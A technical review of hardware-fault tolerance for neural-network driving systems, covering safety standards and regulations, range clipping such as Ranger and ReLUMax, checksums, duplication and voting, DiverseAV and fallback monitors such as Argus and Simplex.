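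The specification requires manufacturers to build an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is low enough. It does not set a maximum share of critical bits or a FIT target for networks. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on every product. Fault-injection results could be part of the evidence, but the manufacturer has to explain why they represent the faults its own chip will have.

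### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force, although ISO now marks its hardware part "to be revised". The comment period on a working draft of that part closed on 3 March 2026. On 14 October ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the next draft, so national standards bodies have until about 6 January 2027 to vote. The new edition is unlikely to appear until later that year. Part 11 is also under revision and had reached a working draft by March.

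ISO's public summary of the hardware draft repeats the scope of the 2018 edition and mentions no change to the metrics or their targets. *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, from the testing and certification company UL, discusses availability and fail-operational design, which keeps a system working after a fault. Both would suit driverless cars, but this is UL's forecast, not the text of the draft.

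### Voluntary standards and binding rules

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a government adopts them into law. Carmakers still often write them into supplier contracts, and a company that ignores them may struggle to defend itself in court. Binding regulations generally require evidence that a car handles faults safely, without setting a FIT limit for its driving computer.

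The UN's vehicle regulations bind countries that have agreed to apply them, including the members of the EU, Britain and Japan. An authority or its testing service examines each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 79 covers steering, Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that needs constant supervision, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may look away. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer must explain how its system handles faults, and the testers check this by simulating failures. Auditors should know ISO 26262, but approval does not depend on meeting the PMHF target.

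Regulation 157 also affects how long a fallback has to last, because the system normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins an emergency stop. It may begin the stop sooner after a severe failure. The UN's vehicle forum had planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force, so this one could not apply before the end of 2026.

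The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers can use another measure if they show that the risk is reasonable compared with human driving. The suggested limit is equivalent to 100 FIT, ten times the ASIL D target. But it covers deaths from every cause, including the network's own mistakes, while the ASIL D target covers hardware failures that violate one safety goal, whether or not anyone dies.

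In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no authority approves the design beforehand. These standards do not require compliance with ISO 26262. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on possible rules for automated driving, an early step that creates no obligations. The lane-keeping analysis by Becker and colleagues is research, and they state that it is not a regulation. NHTSA's main power over a computer that handles faults badly is to demand a recall after the car is on sale.

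China's version of ISO 26262, GB/T 34590, is only a recommendation, but its steering standard, GB 17675, is mandatory. The 2021 edition of GB 17675 includes functional-safety requirements for electronic steering, so parts of the ISO approach are now law in China. In September 2025, the Chinese government published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed, and plans for it to take effect in 2027.

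## Limiting values inside the network

A second computer can catch many of the faults that a network does not mask, but it adds cost, heat and power consumption. A cheaper protection is to limit the values inside the network. Most dangerous bit flips produce a number far larger than any the network computes in normal driving, so software can reduce that number before it reaches the steering.

The best-known version is Ranger, which *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* introduced and tested on Dave and Comma.ai. According to UBC ECE's *Transforming Hardware Faults in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Intel has since adopted Ranger in OpenVINO, a toolkit for running neural networks. This makes Ranger easy for developers to use, but it doesn't show that any car uses it.

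### How Ranger sets and applies its limits

To set each layer's limits for Ranger, an engineer first runs the trained network without faults on a random fifth of its training images and records the smallest and largest output of each activation function. Functions with fixed bounds, such as tanh (−1 to 1), need no measurement. The measurements took about an hour for VGG16, the largest network in the study.

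A script then inserts two operations after each activation function. One replaces any value above the upper limit with that limit, and the other replaces any value below the lower limit with the lower limit. If the limits are 0 and 10, an activation of 7 stays 7 and an activation of 1,026 becomes 10.

The script also extends the limits to pooling and to steps that only rearrange or join values. The correct output of pooling can never exceed the limit of its inputs. In the earlier example, a fault turned a pooled value of 2 into 1,026. Suppose the activation function before the pooling has a limit of 10, and the one after the next convolution has a limit of 1,000. Limiting the pooling output cuts the 1,026 to 10 before it reaches the convolution. Without that limit, the convolution would spread the 1,026 to all its outputs, and the next activation function would cut them only to 1,000.

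The correct value was 2, so an error of 8 remains. Ranger recomputes nothing and relies on the rest of the network to tolerate the smaller error. In the steering example where a fault changed the angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, the faulty run with Ranger gave 156.91 degrees, 0.33 degrees from the correct angle.

### Results for Comma.ai and Dave

As before, the shares of wrong outputs come from random single-bit flips in 32-bit fixed-point values, and the steering figures are averages over the four error thresholds.

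| Network | Wrong outputs without Ranger | With Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers, average | 14.92% | 0.44% | 97% |
| Comma.ai | 24.98% | 0.49% | 98% |
| Dave, original | 20.42% | 7.35% | 64% |
| Dave, retrained to output degrees | 22.54% | about 4.5% | 80% |

The paper's main steering result, a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, uses the retrained Dave. The first figure is exactly the average of 24.98% and 22.54%, and the 4.5% in the table comes from the same calculation. With the original Dave, whose final arctangent magnifies the small errors that remain after clipping, the averages would be 22.70% and 3.92%. The 97.05% coverage in the paper's comparison of Ranger with other methods is for the classifiers.

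Ranger increased the amount of arithmetic by 0.39% in Dave, 0.24% in Comma.ai, and an average of 0.53% across all eight networks. The average running time rose 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds per image. Neither steering network became less accurate on images it had not seen in training.

The range-restriction study also tested flipping two to five bits at once in randomly chosen values. Ranger cut the average share of wrong steering angles from 58.38% to 6.97%. However, these flips were scattered, unlike the rows and blocks of wrong values seen in neutron-beam tests.

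### The price of tighter limits

Setting the limit below the largest recorded value catches more errors but also cuts off some correct values. The team tried this on the retrained Dave. In the table, the 99.9% limit is the value that 99.9% of recorded activations stay below. The root mean square error gives more weight to large mistakes than the plain average does.

| Upper limit | Average steering error without faults | Root mean square error |
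|---|---|---|
| Largest value recorded | 2.65° | 6.07° |
| 99.9% | 2.88° | 8.57° |
| 99% | 4.08° | 12.37° |
| 98% | 4.88° | 13.94° |

With the 99.9% limit, the share of faults that caused a wrong angle fell from about 4.5% to 2.9%. The paper calls the loss of accuracy marginal, and the average error rose by only 9%. But the root mean square error rose by 41%, so the tighter limit must have caused some large mistakes, perhaps on sharp bends.

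The tighter limit seems to do more harm than good in a car. At a fault rate of 1,000 FIT and 30 images a second, the computer processes about 108 billion images per fault. The tighter limit would make steering worse throughout those images to reduce the chance that the one fault produces a wrong angle by 1.6 percentage points.

### Errors that stay within the limits

Clipping does not correct a wrong value that falls within the allowed range. If a layer's upper limit is 10 and a bit flip changes an activation from 0.5 to 8.5, clipping leaves the 8.5 unchanged, and in a steering network part of the error reaches the wheels.

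The number format affects how much this matters. In floating point, harmful flips produce enormous values that are easy to catch. But an 8-bit integer format often covers little more than the normal range, so Ranger has almost nothing to clip. The range-restriction study suggests, without testing it, that Ranger also works with 8-bit numbers, but this seems optimistic for stored activations.

Large errors can still enter an 8-bit network through its 32-bit sums and biases, the constants added to those sums. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) examines activation functions with outputs between 0 and 1 in networks with 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases. These functions cannot limit errors from faults that occur after the last of them. Flipping the top bit of a bias in the output layer gave an error rate of 93% in an 8-bit street-scene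 network tested in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*.

Ranger leaves the last layer unprotected for a similar reason. That layer's outputs are the network's answer, and the team found that limiting them did little good. The study recommends computing the last layer twice. In the student's version of Dave, this would take almost no extra computation because the layer is a single sum of ten products.

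### Clipping on a simulated road

Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger to Learning by Cheating, the end-to-end agent they tested in CARLA. They set Ranger's limits using fault-free drives in cloudy weather, then corrupted weights they had ranked as important. Ranger made the agent more resistant to faults on a curved road, a straight road and a turn at a junction, in every kind of weather tested. It helped most clearly in cloudy weather, which may mean that limits measured in one kind of weather work less well in others.

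Four individual faults show where clipping fails.

| Layer with the corrupted weight | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

The team explains that a value clipped in layer 37 or 38 is still far from the correct one and goes almost directly into the predicted path. One fault per layer is too few to show how often clipping fails near the output, but the results clearly show that clipping shouldn't be judged by open-loop averages alone.

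### Setting outliers to zero

Software can also set an outlier to zero instead of reducing it to the limit. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues compared these two rules and three others in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), using image classifiers in 32-bit floating point. With ten corrupted weights, the unprotected networks mislabelled at least half of the images. Zeroing outliers reduced that share to about 1%, but clipping them to the limit reduced it much less, especially in AlexNet and VGG16.

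The likely reason is that one wrong weight distorts the entire map of where a visual pattern appears. Clipping can set much of that map to its maximum, as if the pattern were present across much of the image. Zeroing removes the pattern, and the network can often work using the others.

But zeroing does more harm when an unusually large value is correct. In VGG16, correct values exceeded Ranger's limits on 5 of 50,000 test images. The range-restriction study reports that zeroing gave wrong answers on "3/5" of the inputs, apparently the same five. If a driving network processing 30 images a second had the same error rate, zeroing would cause a wrong output about every nine minutes, even without a hardware fault. Geissler and colleagues avoided the problem by checking that no correct value in their test images exceeded the limits.

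Iurada and colleagues tested zeroing on street scenes, using the row, column and block errors described earlier. Their activation function, ReLUMax, records the largest value it produces during training and afterwards sets any larger value to zero. The table gives the share of faults that caused critical errors, meaning that at least 1% of the pixels changed or a class of object appeared or vanished.

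| Protection | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.20% | 23.06% |
| Training with simulated faults | 14.43% | 22.97% |
| ReLU with a fixed limit of 6 | 12.16% | 23.10% |
| Fixed limit and training with faults | 10.90% | 21.85% |
| Zeroing based on statistics collected after training | 7.61% | 17.33% |
| ReLUMax | 5.26% | 13.00% |

ReLUMax barely changed accuracy when there were no faults, and the team reports no added delay. With ReLUMax in use, 13% of faults still caused critical errors on real images. Range limits stop nearly all errors in classifiers tested with single bit flips, and those tests therefore overstate how well the limits would work in a car.

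### Transformers and memory errors

Limiting only the activation functions in a transformer leaves much of the network unprotected. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) tested two transformer-based object detectors, partly on driving images. They added limits to the multiplications inside the attention blocks and set outliers, infinities and NaNs to zero. NaNs need separate treatment because comparing a NaN with the limit always gives false, so a test for values above the limit lets them through.

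With the limits in place, faults in the first detector's activations caused almost no false or missing detections, and faults in its weights caused them in less than about 3% of images. The second detector worked properly only when its attention blocks clipped outliers to the limit instead of zeroing them. This mix of clipping and zeroing reduced faulty detections after activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. Engineers therefore can't assume that a rule that works on one network will work on another, even a closely related one.

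Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, applied the idea to the error-correcting code of GPU memory. Their design divides all possible numbers into ranges, for example 16. When the memory stores eight 32-bit values, the hardware works out each value's range and computes 16 check bits from the eight range numbers. When the values are read back, it can identify up to two that have moved to another range and replace each with a typical value from its original range. It can therefore repair up to 64 flipped bits with the same number of check bits as GPU memories already have.

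Unlike Ranger, RangeGuard can catch a value that changes from 0.5 to 6 even when both values are normal for the layer, because its check bits depend on the original value's range. With RangeGuard, a small language model kept working with one flipped bit per million. But it needs a new memory controller and, like ordinary error-correcting memory, does not protect calculations.

### Checksums on matrix multiplications

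Checksums can detect wrong calculations directly, whether or not the result looks normal. Engineers call the method algorithm-based fault tolerance. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices:

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), *A* × *B* = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The chip can also get these sums by adding up the rows of *B* first, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by that single column: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 86, the first row adds up to 105 instead of 41, and the chip detects the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs less than 0.1% as much arithmetic as the multiplication. In practice, smaller matrices and extra memory traffic increase the overhead.

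Floating-point rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a tolerance. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured this rounding in bfloat16 and set the tolerance to allow one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, short of the 90% target set in advance, and none in the lowest fraction bits. The missed fraction-bit flips hardly matter because they changed a value by at most about 3%.

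One false alarm per million matrix multiplications is a high rate for a car. A network that performs eight multiplications per image at 30 images a second would raise a false alarm about every 70 minutes on average. Recomputing one layer after each alarm would take little computation, but an emergency stop each time would be unacceptable.

Khosla also cites a test on 15 real machines with lasting defects, in which checksums missed the corruption on 14. The errors were often small enough to pass as rounding. According to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), outside developers also cannot build the check into the multiplications that dominate AI training, because these run in closed vendor libraries.

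Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the checksums must match exactly, and any difference means an error occurred. Checksums should therefore suit driving chips that multiply 8-bit integers, the format in which clipping helps least.

Checksums can also cover stored weights, but only if the engineer computes the weights' row sums in advance. If the chip computes the sums from already corrupted weights, both sides of the comparison contain the same error.

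### Selective duplication and training with faults

Another option is to repeat only the most vulnerable calculations. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) found in *HarDNN* that on average 30% of the pattern maps in a convolutional network accounted for 76% of the wrong outputs. They ranked the maps by multiplying each one's share of the network's arithmetic by the chance that an error in it would reach the output. The chip then computes the top-ranked maps twice and compares the copies. In SqueezeNet, a small classifier, this made harmful errors a tenth as common with 30% more computation. A mismatch doesn't show which copy is wrong, so the computer still has to repeat the calculation or use some other fallback.

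Duplication and clipping would probably work well together on a steering network. Clipping adds little computation and is effective in the early layers, and duplication could protect the few layers near the output, where clipping fails.

Training with simulated faults adds no computation while the car is driving. But the street-scene results suggest that it does little by itself, and *Safe-NEureka* (2026) notes that better training cannot fully offset faults in the most significant bits. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) point out in *ESupNNet* that the training also changes the network's weights, so a manufacturer cannot keep a network it has already validated.

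Their own method leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small second network that checks whether the scores for all the classes form a plausible pattern. This method detected single errors in the weights with over 90% accuracy. A steering network that outputs a single angle has no such pattern to check.

Engineers can also change vulnerable weights without retraining the network. A floating-point weight just above 1 turns into infinity or NaN if its top exponent bit flips, while a weight just below 1 does not. The street-scene study therefore lowered such weights to just below 1, which required no extra memory or computation. In one version of its network, this reduced the error rate for flips in that bit from 7.76% to 0.72%, but the rate for another exponent bit rose from 5.54% to 10.01%. A more aggressive setting ruined the network even without faults.

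The next table compares the main options. The figures come from different networks and fault types, so small differences mean little.

| Protection | Harmful errors stopped or detected | Extra computation | Corrects the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, steering networks | 64% to 98% | 0.2% to 0.4% | Approximately |
| ReLUMax, street scenes | 44% to 73% | No added delay reported | Approximately |
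| Training with faults, street scenes | 0 to 25% | None while driving | Sometimes |
| Checksums on convolutions | about 30% | under 8% | Depends on the version |
| Selective duplication | about 60% | 30% | No |

The last two rows are estimates from the range-restriction study. The 30% for checksums depends on how many of the study's simulated faults fell in convolutions. It is probably too low for a real chip, because matrix multiplication makes up most of a network's arithmetic, so physical faults should affect it more often than the simulated faults did.

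### What a safety case would need

A manufacturer that relies on clipping has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Geissler and colleagues sketch such a safety case around this formula:

risk = Σ *P*(fault) × [(1 − *P*(detection)) + (1 − *P*(mitigation))] × severity

The sum covers all types of fault. If the limits detect 99% of harmful errors and correct 98% of those, about 3% remain. The team found that at least about 99% of the errors that changed a label also pushed some value out of range. To judge severity, they used traffic-camera images and counted a mistake as critical if, for example, the network mistook a pedestrian for background. Range limits reduced critical and less serious mistakes about equally.

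None of these numbers carries over to a steering network. At the 1,000 FIT assumed earlier, Ranger's results imply that about 74 FIT of wrong angles would remain in the original Dave and 5 FIT in Comma.ai. These figures include harmless single-frame errors but leave out errors below 15 degrees that could be dangerous if they persisted. A manufacturer would need closed-loop tests with thresholds based on speed and duration. The tests would need to use the actual chip's number format and the blocks of wrong values that beam tests produce.

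The safety case also needs evidence for the limits. Engineers must derive them from recordings that include night, rain, low sun and any other conditions the car will drive in, and must measure the limits again each time they retrain the network. They also have to show what happens when a correct value exceeds a limit. Geissler and colleagues assume that the car can recompute the result or use a fallback when the network produces infinities or NaNs, so the safety case has to cover that fallback.

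The limits are also stored in memory, so a fault can corrupt them. If an upper limit changes from 10 to 0.01, it removes most of a layer's activations for every image. If it changes to 10,000, the protection stops working without any visible effect, which would count as a latent fault under ISO 26262. A network like Dave needs only about ten pairs of limits, so the computer can easily store spare copies and compare them.

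Finally, the software should count how often it clips a value. Ranger corrects errors without reporting them, so a permanently damaged circuit could cause clipping in every frame and go unnoticed until a second fault occurred. A particle strike or an unusual scene may cause one clipped value in an hour, but thousands in the same layer would be a reason to take the car off the road.

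## Duplicate computation, monitors and fallback

A second copy of the computation can expose errors that clipping misses, because two working copies with the same input should give nearly the same output. After detecting an error, the system still has to steer the car to a safe place to stop.

### Two copies

In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same program on the same data, and a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. One core often runs a few cycles behind the other, so that a voltage dip affects them at different points in the program. A transient or permanent fault in either core causes a mismatch as soon as it changes an output. Lockstep requires a second core and a comparison circuit, which is practical in the small processors that control brakes and steering motors.

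Large GPUs are harder to run in lockstep because thousands of arithmetic units would have to stay synchronised. Jha and colleagues consider it too expensive to synchronise a whole driving system instruction by instruction. Such a system would also flag many errors that the software would have masked.

Two computers can instead run the driving software separately and compare only their steering, throttle and brake commands. Many harmless errors disappear before reaching those commands. The comparison needs some tolerance, because two healthy GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently.

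If one copy commands 2 degrees of steering and the other 9, at least one is wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which. The average, 5.5 degrees, is wrong if either copy was right. Trusting the copy closer to the previous command fails at the start of a bend, where the correct angle changes quickly and a copy stuck on the old angle would be chosen. Repeating the calculation helps only if the error has gone by then, because a damaged circuit or a corrupted weight will produce the same wrong answer again.

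### Three copies and a vote

With three copies, the computer can use the majority output and keep driving. To outvote *f* faulty copies, it needs 2*f* + 1 copies. After one of three has failed permanently, the remaining two can still detect a disagreement but can no longer resolve it by majority vote.

If each of the three copies has a small chance *p* of failing in a given hour, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3*p*². At 1,000 FIT per copy, *p* is one in a million, and the vote fails at a rate of 0.003 FIT, provided that a failed copy is working again within the hour. But if 1% of the 1,000 FIT comes from causes that make all the copies fail at once, those causes add 10 FIT, which is over 3,000 times as much and equals the whole ASIL D target.

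A single fault can affect every copy of the computation. If all the copies read their weights from the same memory, one corrupted weight gives them all the same wrong steering angle, and the voter accepts it. A failing power supply can stop them all at once. A software bug or a frozen camera image causes the same error in identical copies. The voter can fail too, so designers keep it very simple.

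Lucchetti, Graczyk and Völp (*Toward resilient autonomous driving*, 2023) ran three copies of Apollo's control module in a simulator. They replaced one copy's steering, throttle and brake commands with random noise, and a voter accepted any result on which two copies agreed within a 5-millisecond window. The car stayed on a stable path during a two-minute drive through ten busy junctions. Each extra copy needed 70 megabytes of memory, and voting added 2 milliseconds. The test shows voting works when one copy is obviously wrong, but they injected no bit flips. All three copies also depended on one operating system, which they identify as a remaining single point of failure.

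Apollo's control module needs the fewest computing resources of any of its modules. Perception occupied 6.7 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the team judged that duplicating it would take too many resources. A small end-to-end network would need far fewer. Three copies of DAVE-2 processing 30 images a second need about 5 billion operations per second, less than 0.02% of the capacity of NVIDIA's Xavier chip. However, copies on one chip share its power supply and clock, and current driving models are far larger than DAVE-2.

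### A separate fallback computer

A fallback computer takes over when the main one fails. It can be simpler, because it may only have to bring the car to a safe stop. A crash is easy to detect because the main computer stops sending its regular signal that it is running. A silent error doesn't interrupt that signal, so the fallback also needs a comparison or a monitor to trigger it.

The fallback has to be running before a fault occurs, because restarting a failed module takes too long. In tests by Lucchetti and colleagues, Apollo's perception module took about 3.7 seconds to restart, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 103 metres. During the restart, their system relied on stored predictions of where other road users would go. This worked on a quiet road, but before a busy junction the software classified the predictions as unreliable and stopped the car.

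| Protection | Faults it detects | Can the car keep driving? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep cores | Nearly any fault that changes one core's output | Not without a restart or a fallback | A second core |
| Two computers, commands compared | Faults that change one computer's commands | Not without a fallback | A second computer |
| Three copies with a vote | Faults that change one copy's commands | Yes, on the other two | Two more copies and a voter |
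| Fallback computer | Crashes, and errors that another check reports | Often only to a safe stop | Another computer with its own power |

### DiverseAV: every other frame

Running two identical copies of the driving software on one processor saves hardware but misses permanent faults, because both copies process the same image on the same damaged circuit and make the same mistake. DiverseAV, a 2022 design by Jha and colleagues, avoids this by giving alternate camera frames to the two copies.

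Consecutive frames show almost the same scene but differ in many bits. For example, if a pixel's brightness rises from 95 to 96, six of its eight bits change (01011111 to 01100000). In real driving recordings, the median pixel differed in 8 of its 24 bits from one frame to the next, while the median object moved only five pixels. A damaged circuit is therefore likely to distort the two copies' results differently, even though the correct commands are nearly the same.

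The copy that received the latest frame controls the car. A detector compares its command with the other copy's, averages the difference over the last few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The team set the thresholds by recording the largest differences during three ordinary, fault-free drives of 10 to 15 minutes. Thresholds for throttle and brake depend on the car's speed and acceleration, and those for steering depend on how fast the car is turning. The study assumes that a fallback system takes over after an alarm.

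The team tested the detector on the GPU faults in the three risky situations described earlier. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that occurred in runs ending in an accident or a deviation of more than 2 metres. Recall is the share of those runs in which the detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseAV | 0.87 | 0.87 | The same processors, twice the memory |
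| Two full copies on separate processors | 0.18 | 0.84 | Twice the processors and memory |
| One copy, compared with its own previous command | 0.17 | 0.52 | Almost nothing extra |

DiverseAV's average GPU load rose only from 14% to 15%, because each copy processes half the frames. Main memory use doubled from 431 to 862 megabytes. Without faults, the car stayed within 50 cm of the single-copy system's average path, and most of the difference was along the road rather than across it. The alarms generally came well over a second before a collision.

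### Why exact duplication raised so many false alarms

The fully duplicated system was "loosely coupled", meaning its detector compared only the final commands. Both copies received every frame, so without a fault their commands were almost identical, and the learned thresholds were very tight. If the steering commands never differed by more than 0.1 degrees in training, a fault that shifts one of them by half a degree would raise an alarm, even though the car would barely move off its path. DiverseAV's commands differ from frame to frame even without a fault, so its threshold might be 1.5 degrees, and the same fault would not raise an alarm.

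Neither system raised an alarm in any fault-free run, so these false alarms were all responses to injected faults that turned out to be harmless.

Jha and colleagues argue that such alarms take the car out of service too often, but whether they do depends on how often faults occur. At 1,000 FIT, a car that stopped after every fault would stop once in a million hours. Stops that rare are acceptable if they are safe, and stopping even after a harmless fault is reasonable because the fault may be permanent. The rate of alarms on healthy hardware matters much more, but the tests provide little evidence about it. The 150 fault-free runs lasted 30 to 60 seconds each, or at most 2.5 hours in total. With no alarms in that time, the data rule out only rates above roughly one an hour.

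The recall figures are also uncertain. The DiverseAV campaign had only 37 harmful runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.94, so its small lead over full duplication could be due to chance. Its recall of 0.87 is the best result among several averaging windows and several definitions of a harmful deviation. DiverseAV's advantage is that it performed about as well as full duplication without a second set of processors.

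There are no results for silent CPU errors, because none of the CPU faults caused a hazard. The two copies also share an operating system. The team expects operating system faults to cause crashes or hangs, which the computer would detect anyway.

### Spending the protection where it matters

Wan and colleagues propose matching each module's protection to its sensitivity to faults. They injected bit flips into Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, and measured how often the errors changed its final output. Errors in two small programs at the end of the chain, which filter and pass on the driving commands, did so 71% and 80% of the time. Both programs run in less than 0.1 milliseconds, so duplicating them adds almost no computing time.

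The VAP scheme runs planning and control on duplicate hardware and saves recent messages so that it can rerun a faulty step. Perception and localisation get only a software check for sudden jumps in their output.

| Protection for the whole system | Delay from sensor to command | Extra computing energy | Errors that reached the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | None | 46.5% |
| Check for sudden jumps | 245 ms | 33% | 24.2% |
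| Every calculation done twice on the same hardware | 347 ms | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three copies of the hardware | 164 ms | 170% | 0% |
| Two copies with saved states | 610 ms | 92% | 0% |
| VAP | 173 ms | 4% | 0% |

Three copies raised the computer's power consumption from 175 to 473 watts. Saving and restoring the state of the whole system used less power but added 446 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 13 metres. The same car travels 27 centimetres in the 9 milliseconds that VAP adds.

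The check for sudden jumps did badly on its own because correct driving commands sometimes jump too. In one of the two small programs, 97% of the protection's failures were false alarms, where the check replaced a correct value or reran the program. This is a good reason to use copies close to the actuators rather than plausibility checks.

Wan and colleagues go too far when they write that a 0% error rate can satisfy ASIL D. A test in which no injected error got through doesn't give a failure rate in FIT or cover latent faults in the checks.

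An end-to-end network is also harder to divide this way. Duplicating its last layer and the controller after it takes little computation, but the copies would receive the same inputs. If an earlier layer has already produced a wrong value, both copies calculate the same wrong steering angle.

### Monitors that hand over to a simpler driver

A monitor can also check whether the resulting manoeuvre is safe without checking how the network computed it. Such a monitor may catch both network mistakes and hardware faults. If it switches control to a simpler program, the car can keep moving.

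*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added such a monitor to three end-to-end driving systems in CARLA. Argus takes the network's planned path, predicts how the car and the surrounding traffic will move over the next three seconds, and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and cars stuck in a dangerous place. If most of the last five checks find danger, a rule-based driver takes over. It steers around obstacles and adjusts its speed to whatever is ahead, then returns control to the network after 20 consecutive checks find no danger.

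Argus prevented 64% of violations on average. It took over in time before 94% of them, but about 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. On the larger of two benchmarks, Argus raised the share of routes that the driving system UniAD completed without a violation from only 14% to 40%.

Argus was not tested with injected hardware faults, and the study excludes sensor faults and control delays. Several features suggest that Argus would be slow to catch a false steering command. It has no separate check for leaving the lane, so it might miss a drift into an empty lane. It checks the planned path, so it can detect a command corrupted after planning only once the car begins to move wrongly. With realistic camera processing, each check took about 365 milliseconds, so four checks would take nearly 1.5 seconds, while the earlier motorway example allowed only 0.32 seconds.

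*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Simplex, an older idea in which a simple program that engineers can verify supervises a complex one that they cannot. Its safety layer uses a geometric method to find obstacles in laser-scanner (lidar) data. The method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *x* is the obstacle's distance and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

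Earlier versions braked for anything nearby, even in the next lane. The new version uses the driving network's lane detection to identify which obstacles are in the car's way. When the network missed an obstacle beside the lane, the car finished 7 of 10 runs with the new version and 1 of 10 with the earlier one. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected car hit it every time. Both protected versions always stopped before hitting it, but neither finished the route.

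The team simulated missed obstacles by replaying commands from a drive on an empty road, without injecting any bit flips. The result is still relevant because a hardware fault could make a network overlook an obstacle. However, the safety layer only slows or brakes the car, so it would not correct a wheel turned the wrong way. The guarantee also assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection.

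Hardware faults strain the last of these assumptions most. Lane and obstacle detection come from the same network on the same chip, so one fault could spoil both. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error endangers the car directly, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both detections fail, the danger is

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

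With the earlier version, the chance of danger is only *f*₁, because that safety layer doesn't rely on the network. If all three chances are 50%, the chance of danger is 62.5% with the new version, 50% with the earlier one and 75% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the extra risk and exclude double failures from the guarantee.

### openpilot's alerts and the human driver

Openpilot uses the driver as its fallback, warning them and giving up control when its safety checks fail. Schmedding and colleagues recorded how often this happened in the simulations where they flipped two bits in one weight.

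| Corrupted weight | Driver had to take over | At least one hazard | Alert that the planner found no workable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4% | 2.6% | 19.8% |
| One of the top 500 | 21.0% | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| One of the top 50 | 18.3% | 22.7% | 4.0% |

Faults in the most important weights caused almost nine times as many hazards as random faults but slightly fewer takeovers, probably because of how the planner alert works. The alert appears when the planning software cannot find any steering or speed that fits the network's output, which may happen when a fault makes that output absurd. If a fault instead shifts a lane line by a metre, the planner computes a smooth path to the wrong place and raises no alert.

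The other alerts, for communication errors and for steering at its limit, were rare. The three kinds together account for at most 8.3% of the top-50 runs, so more than half of the takeovers in that group are unexplained.

The study treats a handover as successful protection, which is reasonable only if the driver is paying attention. Some alerts may also have come too late, because with random faults, hazards typically began 5 to 10 seconds into the drive, while takeovers happened close to the 10-second mark.

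### What replaces the driver

Learning by Cheating, the driverless agent in the same study, has no alerts or safety checks. A real driverless car must do automatically what openpilot leaves to the driver. It must detect the failure, have enough information about the road to choose a safe place to stop, and still have working steering, brakes and power.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, listed redundant steering, braking, power and computing in its safety report, along with thousands of fault checks per second (Waymo, 2017). Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo’s Backup Systems* describes a secondary computer that always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the main computer.

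Waymo's current design appears to go further. *A look under our trunk* (Waymo, 2026) compares the company's computer to "two independent engines". The computer's two halves normally work in parallel as one unit, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. SiliconANGLE reports that the computer contains two custom chips, so that one can continue if the other goes offline.

The engine comparison fits two designs. In one, both halves of the computer do the same work, so they can compare results and detect silent errors, but they need other evidence to decide which half is right. In the other, the halves divide the work, which makes fuller use of the hardware in normal driving but leaves neither half with a second result to check against. A chip that goes offline is easier to handle than a silent error in both designs, because its failure is obvious.

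In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo also argues against leaving everything to one network. It warns that models which turn pixels directly into steering commands risk "black box failures", and says it has added an independent element to its own system. Waymo's concern is that nobody can follow the network's decisions, but an independent check could also help with hardware faults if it runs on separate hardware.

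Wan and colleagues give a short second-hand account of other manufacturers' chips. They write that Tesla's self-driving chip duplicates all its processing logic and keeps one copy as a backup, and that NVIDIA's Orin chips allow full duplication and lockstep operation. A carmaker that buys a chip with such a feature still has to decide whether to use it.

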